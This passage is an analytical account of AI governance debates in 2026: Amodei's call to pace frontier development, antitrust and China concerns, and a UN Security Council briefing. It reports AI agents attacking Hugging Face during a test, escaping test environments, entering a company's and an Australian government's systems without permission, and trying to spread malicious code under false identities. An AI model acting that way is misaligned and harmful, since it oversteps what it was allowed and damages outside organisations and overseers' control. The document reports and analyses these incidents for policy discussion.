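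The attack also exposed a gap in rules that focus on release. The licensing Altman proposed in 2023, SB 1047's ban on unsafe releases and the power to block models that Amodei proposed would all apply mainly when a company offers a model to customers. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, and one of the models involved had never been released. A law would have to cover how labs train, test and contain models internally to deal with such a case. Amodei's proposal partly did this through security standards and compulsory incident reports, but its central power, to block a model, would have come too late in this case.

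Stricter testing before release might not have found the problem either. The government had cleared GPT-5.6 days earlier, under a policy concerned with what a model could do in cyberattacks rather than how hundreds of agents behave once they find each other. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers did not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

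Hugging Face had agreed to none of this, which weakened the case for leaving safety to voluntary commitments. A lab that takes a risk with its own systems has a reason to be careful, but less reason to consider the damage to others. The investigation was also voluntary. OpenAI had let the three researchers in, and their agreement with the company limited them to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. After an aircraft accident in the United States, by contrast, a federal board can investigate without the airline's invitation.

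In September the heads of several labs called for slowing AI development together, and on 23 September Hugging Face described the attack to the Security Council.

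## September 2026: company chiefs ask to slow down together

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay asking every frontier lab to improve its models more slowly. Within hours, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him. None of the four promised to train models more slowly, and American competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing to do so. Two days later, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

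### Pressure from inside the labs

Employees had made a similar request in July, when more than 1,000 staff at AI companies signed a petition for the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had also posted about the subject before Amodei's essay appeared.

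Around 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He feared that Anthropic and its competitors were racing to build systems they could not control. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he had trained models for three years at two companies, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and also called for pacing AI development. Some people dismissed him as inexperienced or attention-seeking.

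Joe Benton, who had left a safety team at Anthropic, was harder to dismiss on those grounds. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) quotes his 11 September post, which said that many safety researchers felt their companies were trapped. If a company stopped, less conscientious people would take its place, but if it continued, it might take part in enormous harm. Company chiefs had described the same collective action problem to the Senate in 2023.

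### Two reasons and a forecast

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave his reasons for wanting to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He thought this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

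His other reason was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He thought it would be a mistake to treat the attack as OpenAI's failure alone, because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. The damage might run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

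Amodei gives better reasons for the direction of this forecast than for its dates. If agents become much more capable and stay as badly behaved as those in July, the next attack will probably be worse. But he calls the forecast "my worry" and gives no calculation with it to show why the danger is months away rather than several years away. A takeover of the internet would also require defenders to fall behind, and they use AI too. The forecast period runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to say whether he was right.

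Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders should confirm they have done so. He does not mean a halt to training. He thought the pause that others proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He believed that researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of safety work before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

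### Evaluators with desks and badges

Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside experts with lasting, employee-like access to a lab. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trained its models and the finished products. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that they would get desks, badges, company laptops and permissions mostly comparable to those of internal risk teams.

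Anthropic could do this without anyone's permission, and Amodei committed the company to it immediately. He asked governments to require the same of other frontier labs. The proposal fits the July incident, which began during an internal test and which outsiders could investigate only afterwards.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Anthropic's evaluators could report a broken promise, but Amodei did not propose letting them fine the company or stop a training run, though a law could add those powers.

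Evaluators also need to be independent of the company they watch. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says Anthropic later hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A firm paid that much has a reason to keep its client happy. The magazine also questioned the independence of METR, which Amodei named as a possible evaluator. It says METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. METR takes no money from AI companies. Still, a government that required embedded evaluators would have to decide who chooses and pays them.

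On 13 September, a CBS interviewer asked Amodei whether inspectors could keep up with such fast-moving technology. He replied that they could at least tell companies how fast they were able to follow, which could help set a speed limit, as 龙 reported in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*.

### Limits within and between countries

Amodei next wanted frontier labs in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering such a deal, gives an example. If a model could exploit software vulnerabilities by itself at a certain success rate, its developer would have to show that the model met specified alignment standards before developing it further or deploying it. Labs could also limit inputs, such as the computing power for training or the use of AI to improve AI.

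Limits on inputs are easier to write down than limits on capability, but Amodei conceded that companies might be able to game them.

Amodei thought regulation of all US frontier labs would be the most effective way to slow down, because it would also cover labs that did not want to cooperate. But laws take time, so in September he also wanted companies to work together on voluntary standards. Even this required the government to either mediate between the companies or relax competition law for them. In November he set out principles for a law regulating the labs in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

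The last part of the plan was for the United States and other democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Only governments could make these agreements. Amodei described four possible levels of ambition:

1. A ban on using AI to help make biological weapons.
2. Testing of powerful models before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks.
3. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.
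4. A full pause, which he considered unlikely because it would be extremely difficult to verify.

He compared the speed limit to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The newspaper proposes the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water as a better precedent. That treaty left out underground tests, which other countries could not reliably detect. An AI agreement limited to what governments can currently observe would probably leave out recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei most wanted to slow.

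Amodei also called for a global standards body, but admitted that it would not be easy to give it "real teeth".

### What the other executives agreed to

Altman made the clearest commitment. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* quotes his post, in which he agreed that frontier AI development needs to be paced and said this had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks. He called giving independent evaluators employee-like access a great idea and added, "we will do the same". Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, wrote that Amodei was right and reposted his own 2023 warning.

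Hassabis, by then Google DeepMind's chair, wrote that the details needed work but "the direction is correct". He pointed to his own proposal for an industry-wide standards body, which Deutscher (2026) had reported in July in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*. According to Río Negro's *Google respaldó una pausa en la inteligencia artificial y propuso controles obligatorios*, Google modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers, and wanted 30-day safety checks before a model's release. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the business, so a true equivalent for AI would have the powers that Karpf found missing from Amodei's evaluators.

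Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, counts Satya Nadella of Microsoft among those who agreed and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia as the dissenter. Huang spoke two days before Amodei's essay came out, so he was rejecting the general idea of a slowdown rather than Amodei's plan. Nvidia sells the chips that the race depends on, and Huang had lobbied the White House to let it sell them to China.

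| Executive | Position on slowing down | Measure promised in reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed | Independent evaluators with employee-like access |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | Agreed | None |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Agreed with the direction | None, though he restated his proposal for a standards body |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Agreed, according to Parekh | None reported |
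| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Disagreed, before the essay appeared | None |

Two labs had therefore promised to let outsiders watch them, but none had promised to slow down. The evaluators could still make a later promise to slow down easier to trust, which matters if labs race mainly because each expects the others to cheat.

Some politicians wanted more. The Tribune's *Direction is correct* quotes Rishi Sunak, who hosted the Bletchley summit as prime minister and now advises Anthropic. He wrote that voluntary testing before release had been right for 2023 but was no longer enough, and that the pace of research was too important to leave to the labs. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Amodei opposed a complete ban because it would give up the medical benefits.

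### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that courts automatically condemn some agreements among competitors, including those that fix prices or restrict output, and judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

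A pacing agreement could look like a restriction on output. If all the big carmakers agreed to release new models half as often, drivers would wait longer for better cars while the companies saved money on development. Labs that jointly delayed their next models would be doing something similar.

A safety motive might not protect the companies under antitrust law. In 1978 an engineers' association told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work, and the court rejected the defence. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks no safety justification is likely to save an agreement that a court sees as purely a restriction on output. Labs would be legally safer if they funded safety research together while each set its own timetable, but they would then have no agreement on pace.

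Amodei acknowledged the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain kinds of safety conversations. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the request as permission for rival labs to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Permission to discuss limits does not include permission to carry them out, so a waiver would have to make clear whether it also covered any resulting deal. Amodei told CBS that the government had to be in the room when companies discussed how fast it was safe to release products.

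Altman argued that safety work need not wait for a waiver. That is true of embedded evaluators, which each lab can admit without consulting its rivals, and of any slowdown a lab decides on alone. A joint limit requires labs to coordinate with their rivals, so the question of a waiver remains.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported.

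The public replies look like weak evidence for that claim. A court would need to find an agreement, and several executives can share an opinion without making one. The only measure Altman promised to copy was the use of evaluators, which doesn't restrict anyone's output. American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, even if the regulation would hurt their competitors. Private messages or meetings about release dates would be much stronger evidence. Even a weak lawsuit may discourage executives from discussing safety with each other.

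In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' answers on the subject in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies would then know which kinds of cooperation the authorities did not intend to challenge, and the law would still apply to genuine cartels. Guidance would not necessarily protect the labs from private plaintiffs like the chatbot subscribers, so a cautious company might still refuse to agree on a pace.

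In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) went further and called the request for an exemption a ruse. They argued that there were other ways to structure safety talks until Washington provided real leadership.

### The cartel objection

The economic objection to pacing would remain even if the government made pacing legal. A cartel has to limit its members' output, catch those who cheat and keep newcomers out. The American Conservative argued that Amodei's plan would help the leading labs do all three. They could cut their spending on training without fear that a more aggressive competitor would overtake them. Start-ups would struggle to pay for compliance, and chip controls would hold back the Chinese labs that offer cheap open models.

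The magazine compared the embedded evaluators to a rule requiring railways to publish their rates, which the old American railway cartels lobbied for. The rule let each railway see whether the others were secretly undercutting it. Evaluators could similarly reassure each lab that its rivals were not racing ahead.

Monitoring could help companies enforce a cartel, but a safety agreement would also need it to verify compliance, just as arms control treaties need inspectors. Monitoring alone therefore does not distinguish a cartel from a sincere attempt to reduce a shared danger. Who sets the limits and what they cover matter more. Limits that a government published for specific dangerous capabilities, with labs still competing on price and quality, would leave less room for abuse than limits that executives negotiated in private. Amodei thought regulation would work best, though he also wanted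 companies to set voluntary standards in parallel.

The point about spending is harder to answer, because labs would save money by slowing down together, and the company in front would benefit most if everyone kept their places. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic design the rules, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented, since a safety rule can be both profitable for an industry and necessary.

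### Could the labs slow down by themselves?

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, replied that the companies were free to slow down now. He said that if Amodei believed progress was too fast, nothing prevented him from delaying Anthropic's next model.

The usual answer is the collective action problem, which Benton described from an employee's point of view. It explains why Amodei wanted an industry-wide limit, but a leading lab could still delay its own work, at least for a short time. According to Holland & Knight, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a form of training by trial and error) after the Hugging Face incident, slowed its broader development, and stopped work on its next-generation Astra model for a time.

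So Sacks's point partly holds against Anthropic. If it was ahead, it could have given up part of its lead while it waited for others to agree, which would have been stronger evidence of sincerity than an essay. But a short delay by one company would not have given the world the year or two that Amodei wanted.

Also, Sacks probably did not want the companies to accept his invitation. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts".

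### The timing before the share offerings

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published the essay. The New Indian Express put the company's expected value at more than $2 trillion, and Karpf noted that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. A warning that a product could soon take over the internet also suggests to investors that the product is extremely powerful. Karpf thought it telling that Amodei was very concerned about the risks, but not enough to delay the offering.

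OpenAI postponed its offering until 2027, citing concerns about safety and the need for more cooperation between government and industry. The American Conservative suggested that the company's growing losses were part of the reason.

Amodei's requests fit poorly with the suspicion that the essay was an advertisement. Investors pay high prices for AI companies because they expect fast growth, and he was asking for slower progress, outside inspectors who might find something embarrassing, and a ban on chip sales to a huge market. He had also asked for binding safety tests in 2023, long before the offering. He may still have had a commercial motive, since a reputation for safety helps Anthropic win customers.

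The offering may matter more for its later effects. Holland & Knight list duties to shareholders among the legal risks of a pacing agreement. Once outside investors own more of a lab, its directors may find it harder to justify giving up revenue for a voluntary commitment. They could justify the loss much more easily if the law required them to slow down.

### The fear of losing to China

Amodei argued that American companies should slow down by no more than their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, he expected those projects to pull ahead and either run the risks that American labs were trying to avoid or enable China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

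He therefore wanted to lengthen the lead. He urged governments to stop sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, crack down on smuggling, and close off remote access to chips in overseas data centres. He also wanted better protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation.

Leavy (2026) still argued in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that a slowdown would help Beijing. People worry about this because the American lead is small. 80,000 Hours put the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones. In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best downloadable model, which was Chinese, trailed the best public closed models by only about three months.

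Amodei hoped to gain a year or two. If Chinese labs kept up their pace, American labs would use up a lead of six and a half months about halfway through the first year. They would then have to speed up again under Amodei's own condition. The plan therefore needs a longer lead, Chinese cooperation, or both. Amodei hoped that a wider lead over the next three to five years would make China more willing to negotiate limits. But he also feared a catastrophic attack within six to twelve months, so the negotiations could come years too late.

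Chinese progress may depend partly on American progress, however. 80,000 Hours argued that Chinese labs could not keep up without American chips. Chinese labs that train their models on the answers of American models would also have less to copy if those models improved more slowly. If so, a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, and the American lead would last longer than the simple calculation suggests.

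Chip controls depend on the US government, whose policy was looser than Amodei wanted. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported that Trump restricted the most advanced chips but was open to selling China Nvidia's H200. A crackdown could lead Beijing to cut off rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones.

Other critics thought Amodei was too hostile to China to get an agreement. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, complained that Amodei implied without evidence that people in China did not care about losing control of AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but asked which capabilities it had to lead in and how a better model would lead to military domination. He also warned that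 an overwhelming American lead could tempt China to act against Taiwan or American AI companies while it thought it still could.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026), the law professor Peter Salib argued that China would never accept a deal that kept it permanently in second place. He wanted the United States to use the threat of trade restrictions to get a mutual agreement. The United States would offer to relax chip controls in return for verifiable limits, whereas Amodei wanted the controls to preserve the American lead.

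The New Indian Express reached a similar conclusion from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute's mathematical model of a two-country race. In one scenario, the leader pauses and the country behind speeds up to overtake it, which is what Amodei fears. According to the newspaper, this danger ends in the model when the country behind comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, not when it has fewer chips. So sharing evidence about incidents with Beijing might achieve more than Amodei's export controls. The newspaper counted three paragraphs on chips in his essay and one sentence on sharing such data.

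### Trump's answer

Trump gave the first official answer on 14 September, when he dismissed the fears as a hoax. He also asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express responded by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. Trump's objection conflicts with the cartel objection, since the same rules can hardly both bankrupt the leading labs and protect their profits.

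Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump also said "whoever wins AI wins". Trump shared Amodei's wish to stay ahead of China but saw it as a reason not to slow down at all. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and exclude China from global AI governance.

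## 23 September 2026: Altman and Amodei address the Security Council

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei told the Security Council that people could lose control of the AI their companies were building. France had invited them, along with Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel, and Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. All four wanted better reporting when AI systems go wrong, but only Bengio asked for licences. Britain and France supported common rules. The United States, whose President Trump had called fears of AI a "hoax" nine days earlier, rejected global regulation, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

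### How AI came back to the Council

Council members had already discussed AI in private on 2 September, in an informal interactive dialogue. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) describes the dialogue as having a practical focus. The meeting was off the record, so the public cannot tell which members wanted the Council to do more.

The Scientific Panel then published a brief on AI agents as the General Assembly opened its new session. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the Panel examined the July attack on Hugging Face. Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* that the Panel concluded the incident gave no assurance that people could reliably control such agents.

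The Panel can only analyse existing evidence, so its brief probably added few facts to what OpenAI and outside investigators had already published. But 117 governments had voted to appoint the Panel, which made its account harder to dismiss as a company's marketing or a campaigner's exaggeration.

France held the Council presidency that month, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called the meeting. In October he explained why in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026), citing the attack on Hugging Face, a Franco-American company, and several incidents involving Anthropic. Versions of Anthropic's Claude model had entered a company's systems without permission and tried to distribute malicious code under false identities, although they were not supposed to have internet access.

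Barrot pointed out that both labs had already promised to secure their models better, so the incidents are an argument against relying on voluntary commitments. He also thought it naive to assume governments knew about every incident.

There were other incidents besides the two he described. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were also involved in a May incident at RubyGems, which distributes software packages. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude reached other organisations' real systems during tests. Google models had also escaped their test environments, according to EFE's *Anthropic alerta en ONU de riesgos de IA* (2026).

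### France's case for using the Council

France linked AI to threats to international peace, arguing that AI makes dual-use expertise, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, easier to obtain in cyber operations, biology and chemistry. Russia had told the Council in 2023 that nobody had shown a general link between AI and such threats.

According to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*, a European diplomat made a different argument to reporters before the meeting. The diplomat said the main aim was to draw attention to the practical risks of losing control of AI, and the key question was whether algorithms interacting with each other could one day trigger a war.

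The argument about expertise has the stronger precedent. In Resolution 1540 the Council found that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatens international peace, and a model that helps people make such weapons adds to that threat. A war started by algorithms would also fall within the Council's remit, but the attacks Barrot cited had hit companies.

On the day of the meeting, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated an Australian government website in June. The site held statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The agent accessed public and non-public files, according to The Indian Express article *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

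Albanese considered the direct effects minor but the breach "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in November. Australia's alliance with the United States limited the diplomatic damage. If an American company's agent accidentally got into a Chinese or Russian ministry, officials there might reasonably take it for espionage. Such a misunderstanding is a more plausible route from a failed test to an international crisis than algorithms starting a war by themselves.

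France did not have to prove any of this to hold a briefing, since only enforcement measures need a finding under Article 39.

Security Council Report accurately called this the Council's first meeting focused specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Speakers had warned of AI escaping human control at all three earlier formal meetings, but those meetings covered AI and security in general, including disinformation, peacekeeping and autonomous weapons. This time loss of control was the main subject, and members had actual incidents to discuss.

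### Who spoke, and what they wanted

A French official announced the speakers the day before, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). Bengio was to speak first, followed by Altman, Amodei and Delangue. Altman came to the chamber, while Amodei and Delangue spoke by video.

No Chinese company spoke, and neither did Google, Meta or SpaceX. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report from China's state news agency, lists the same four invited speakers. The Council therefore did not hear from Chinese labs whether they would accept the standards that their American rivals were proposing.

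| Speaker | Main dangers | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, Scientific Panel | Catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control | Licences for frontier AI; a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Loss of control and concentration of power | Common standards for measuring capabilities, risks and safeguards; rapid incident reporting; secure channels for warnings |
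| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Misuse and loss of control | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons; systems for evaluation and verification; common testing standards; compulsory notification of serious incidents |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Unequal access to powerful AI | Stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents; support for open models |

Incident reporting is the only request that all four made. The Australian case shows why they might agree on it. The agent entered the website in June, and Information Age reported that the government did not hear about it until September. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical incidents to the state, but not to notify a foreign government when an agent enters its systems.

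A reporting system also needs a definition of an incident, which is why Bengio asked for one. An agent that leaves its test environment but affects nothing outside it might count as an incident in one country and a routine bug in another. If each lab decides for itself what counts, the labs that report most candidly will look the most dangerous.

### Altman asks for standards

Altman told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. He also said that companies should not train a model unless they could make a strong case that it would stay under human control, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026).

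Taken literally, the statement about risk would rule out frontier AI, because nobody can show that the risk is zero. The condition on training is more practical. It applies before a model exists, so it could prevent accidents during internal tests, which rules about release could not. But Altman does not seem to have explained who would decide whether a company's case was strong enough. If the company decides, the condition is much like the promise the labs made in Seoul.

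He wanted national and international standards that complement each other, so that countries could compare evidence and check compliance. Governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts would share information about new threats and vulnerabilities through secure channels. He also said the standards should not entrench established companies and should work for developers of both open and closed models, which partly addresses the worry about regulatory capture.

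Altman's requests came from *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, a paper OpenAI had published two days earlier. OpenAI wanted the United States to lead the work on standards. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, the company said the standards would not automatically create licensing, compulsory reviews before release or approval requirements.

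This was the biggest change from Altman's first appearance before the US Senate, where he had proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licences. His new position was closer to what he told senators in 2025. Altman said each country could decide how to bring the standards into its own law, ITHome reported in *OpenAI CEO 奥尔特曼联合国演讲*. A government could therefore still add licences, but OpenAI was not asking any government to do so.

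Altman said in his speech that rival countries had cooperated before on powerful new technologies and had to do so again. OpenAI's paper proposed starting from existing networks that include Japan, India, Britain, France and South Korea. NDTV Profit does not list China among the countries involved. Agreement may be quicker if American allies write the standards first, but China has complained at the Council since 2023 about a few countries writing rules for everyone else.

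Altman said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that governments accountable to their people should help shape them. He also said that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. He did not specify what would make the company slow down or for how long, so outsiders would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken the promise.

He argued for urgency partly by pointing to the speed of progress. Three years earlier, he said, OpenAI's models could do only grade-school arithmetic. A few weeks before the meeting, one of them had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move.

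### Amodei asks for narrow agreements

Amodei called AI the most important security issue facing the world. He told the Council that four years earlier AI could barely write a line of code, and that it now wrote most of the code at Anthropic. If progress continued for another year or two, or perhaps less, he expected it to produce "a country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for a very large number of AI systems, each as capable as a leading expert.

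Amodei argued that misuse and loss of control were serious enough for the Security Council to address, not only ministries of economics or technology. This supported France's decision to hold the meeting there. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also repeated his call to pace AI development.

But his specific requests were modest compared with that call. His September essay described four levels of international agreement, and he asked the Council for something close to the two least ambitious. That was realistic, since any binding text would need the consent of both the United States and China.

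A ban on AI-made biological weapons would be hard for any government to oppose in public, but it would add little if it covered only the people who make the weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its member states to develop them, and Resolution 1540 requires every country to prohibit non-state actors from making them, with or without AI. A terrorist who used a chatbot to make one would already be breaking the law in almost every country that has carried out the resolution.

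The ban would matter more if it placed duties on AI developers. Governments could require them to test whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, to block such help, and to protect the model from thieves who might remove its safeguards. The Council could write these duties into a resolution modelled on Resolution 1540, as Morocco had suggested for AI in general a year earlier. There is no sign that Amodei gave members a draft or chose between the two versions.

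Amodei's request for verification addresses a known weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Governments would need ways to evaluate frontier models and check that others were keeping an agreement. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he wanted states to be able to assess frontier capabilities for themselves. Otherwise, each would have to trust what its rivals' companies said.

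EFE reported that he also wanted mandatory reporting of incidents "significant" for global security. This was the clearest request for a binding duty that either lab chief made that day. It would change little for Anthropic, which already publishes such incidents, but it would oblige less open competitors to do the same.

Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make sure each technology it released was safe. Like Altman's, this promise depends on the company's own judgement of what is necessary. It also covers only releases, although Anthropic's four known intrusions happened during tests.

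He asked the governments in the room to put aside their differences. Eleven days earlier he had urged democracies to tighten chip controls on China. The two positions are compatible if China accepts safety agreements while cut off from the best hardware, but he did not explain to the Council why China should accept them on those terms.

### Bengio argues that the race is a choice

Since 2023, company chiefs had told governments that they could not slow down alone because their rivals would overtake them. Bengio told the Council not to accept this. He said the race was "not a law of nature" but the product of choices the companies had made, and that the companies could slow down, as they had said they would if they could.

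He is right that nothing physical or legal forces a lab to train its next model this year. OpenAI had paused some of its training after the July attack, and Altman, who spoke right after Bengio, confirmed to the Council that the company could slow down without waiting for anyone else. A handful of executives could also change the pace of frontier AI development, which would not be true in a market with thousands of firms.

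The companies' best reply is that a company could slow down alone, but doing so would not be effective. If OpenAI stopped for a year and its competitors did not, they would build almost the same AI systems. This argument supports rules that bind every company, so it is weak when it comes from a lab that opposes such rules.

Bengio similarly called for licences for frontier AI and wanted governments to agree on binding international frameworks instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. His call for licences suggests that he did not expect the labs to choose well by themselves. He was arguing mainly against the idea that governments have no alternative to the race.

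But governments are also making choices about the race. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States was well ahead of China and would stay ahead. Bengio acknowledged that trust among nations was fragile, but said the race threatened them all. A licence from Washington would not reassure Americans who fear Chinese labs, so Bengio's proposal also needs the international agreements he asked for.

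Bengio also responded to the suspicion that the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt. He said independent experts had confirmed the dangerous behaviour, and that the agents had done things that "would be crimes if committed by a human". This is stronger evidence than the lab chiefs' own statements, because neither the victims nor the outside investigators were selling the models. It shows that the agents behaved badly, but how soon such behaviour could become catastrophic is still a matter of judgement. Bengio's description of the dangers as "real and imminent" goes further than the incidents alone can prove.

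His role at the meeting was slightly awkward because he co-chaired the Scientific Panel, whose reports are not allowed to prescribe policy, and he was asking the Council for licences. A government that had opposed the Panel from the start, such as the United States, could use that to question the Panel's neutrality.

### Delangue warns against concentrating AI

Delangue had the most direct experience of an attack by AI agents and was the least worried about powerful AI itself. He told the Council that the biggest risk was its "asymmetry", according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). He meant that attackers might have better tools than defenders, and a few companies and countries might have far more capable AI than everyone else.

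His main example was Hugging Face, which had used AI to fight off OpenAI's agents. The company relied on a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Safeguards that stop a model from helping a hacker can also stop it from helping the victim, who needs to analyse the same malicious code.

The example supports giving defenders access to strong models, but it does not settle whether everyone should have them, because an attacker can use a model with few restrictions just as easily. Labs could instead give vetted defenders versions with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic had done with Mythos. The labs and their governments would then choose who qualifies, so Delangue's objection to concentrated power would apply here too.

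His company also has an interest in the answer, because it hosts open models and depends on developers releasing them. Yann LeCun was in the same position when he recommended open models to the Council in 2024 on behalf of Meta.

Delangue criticised "fear-based narratives" and descriptions of AI that borrow from science fiction or treat software as a person. Barrot, who chaired the meeting, compared the state of AI to the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

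### Trump and Kratsios reject global control

On 22 September, the day before the executives spoke, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. He said AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and promised not to stifle it, but added that his government would watch it closely through the Department of Justice.

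He compared warnings about AI with warnings about climate change and said the same people were behind both, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*. The comparison does not fit Altman and Amodei, who were about to address the Council, because they run companies that build the technology. He also announced that his government would call AI "super intelligence", because he thought the word "artificial" made it sound fake.

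António Guterres spoke to the Assembly the same day and asked for nearly the opposite. The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’* reports that he wanted the leading countries to share information about new safety risks, cooperate on testing and work towards a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight".

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, repeated the American position in the Council. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said. He wanted the Council and similar bodies to share best practices that help each country build its own expertise. He warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

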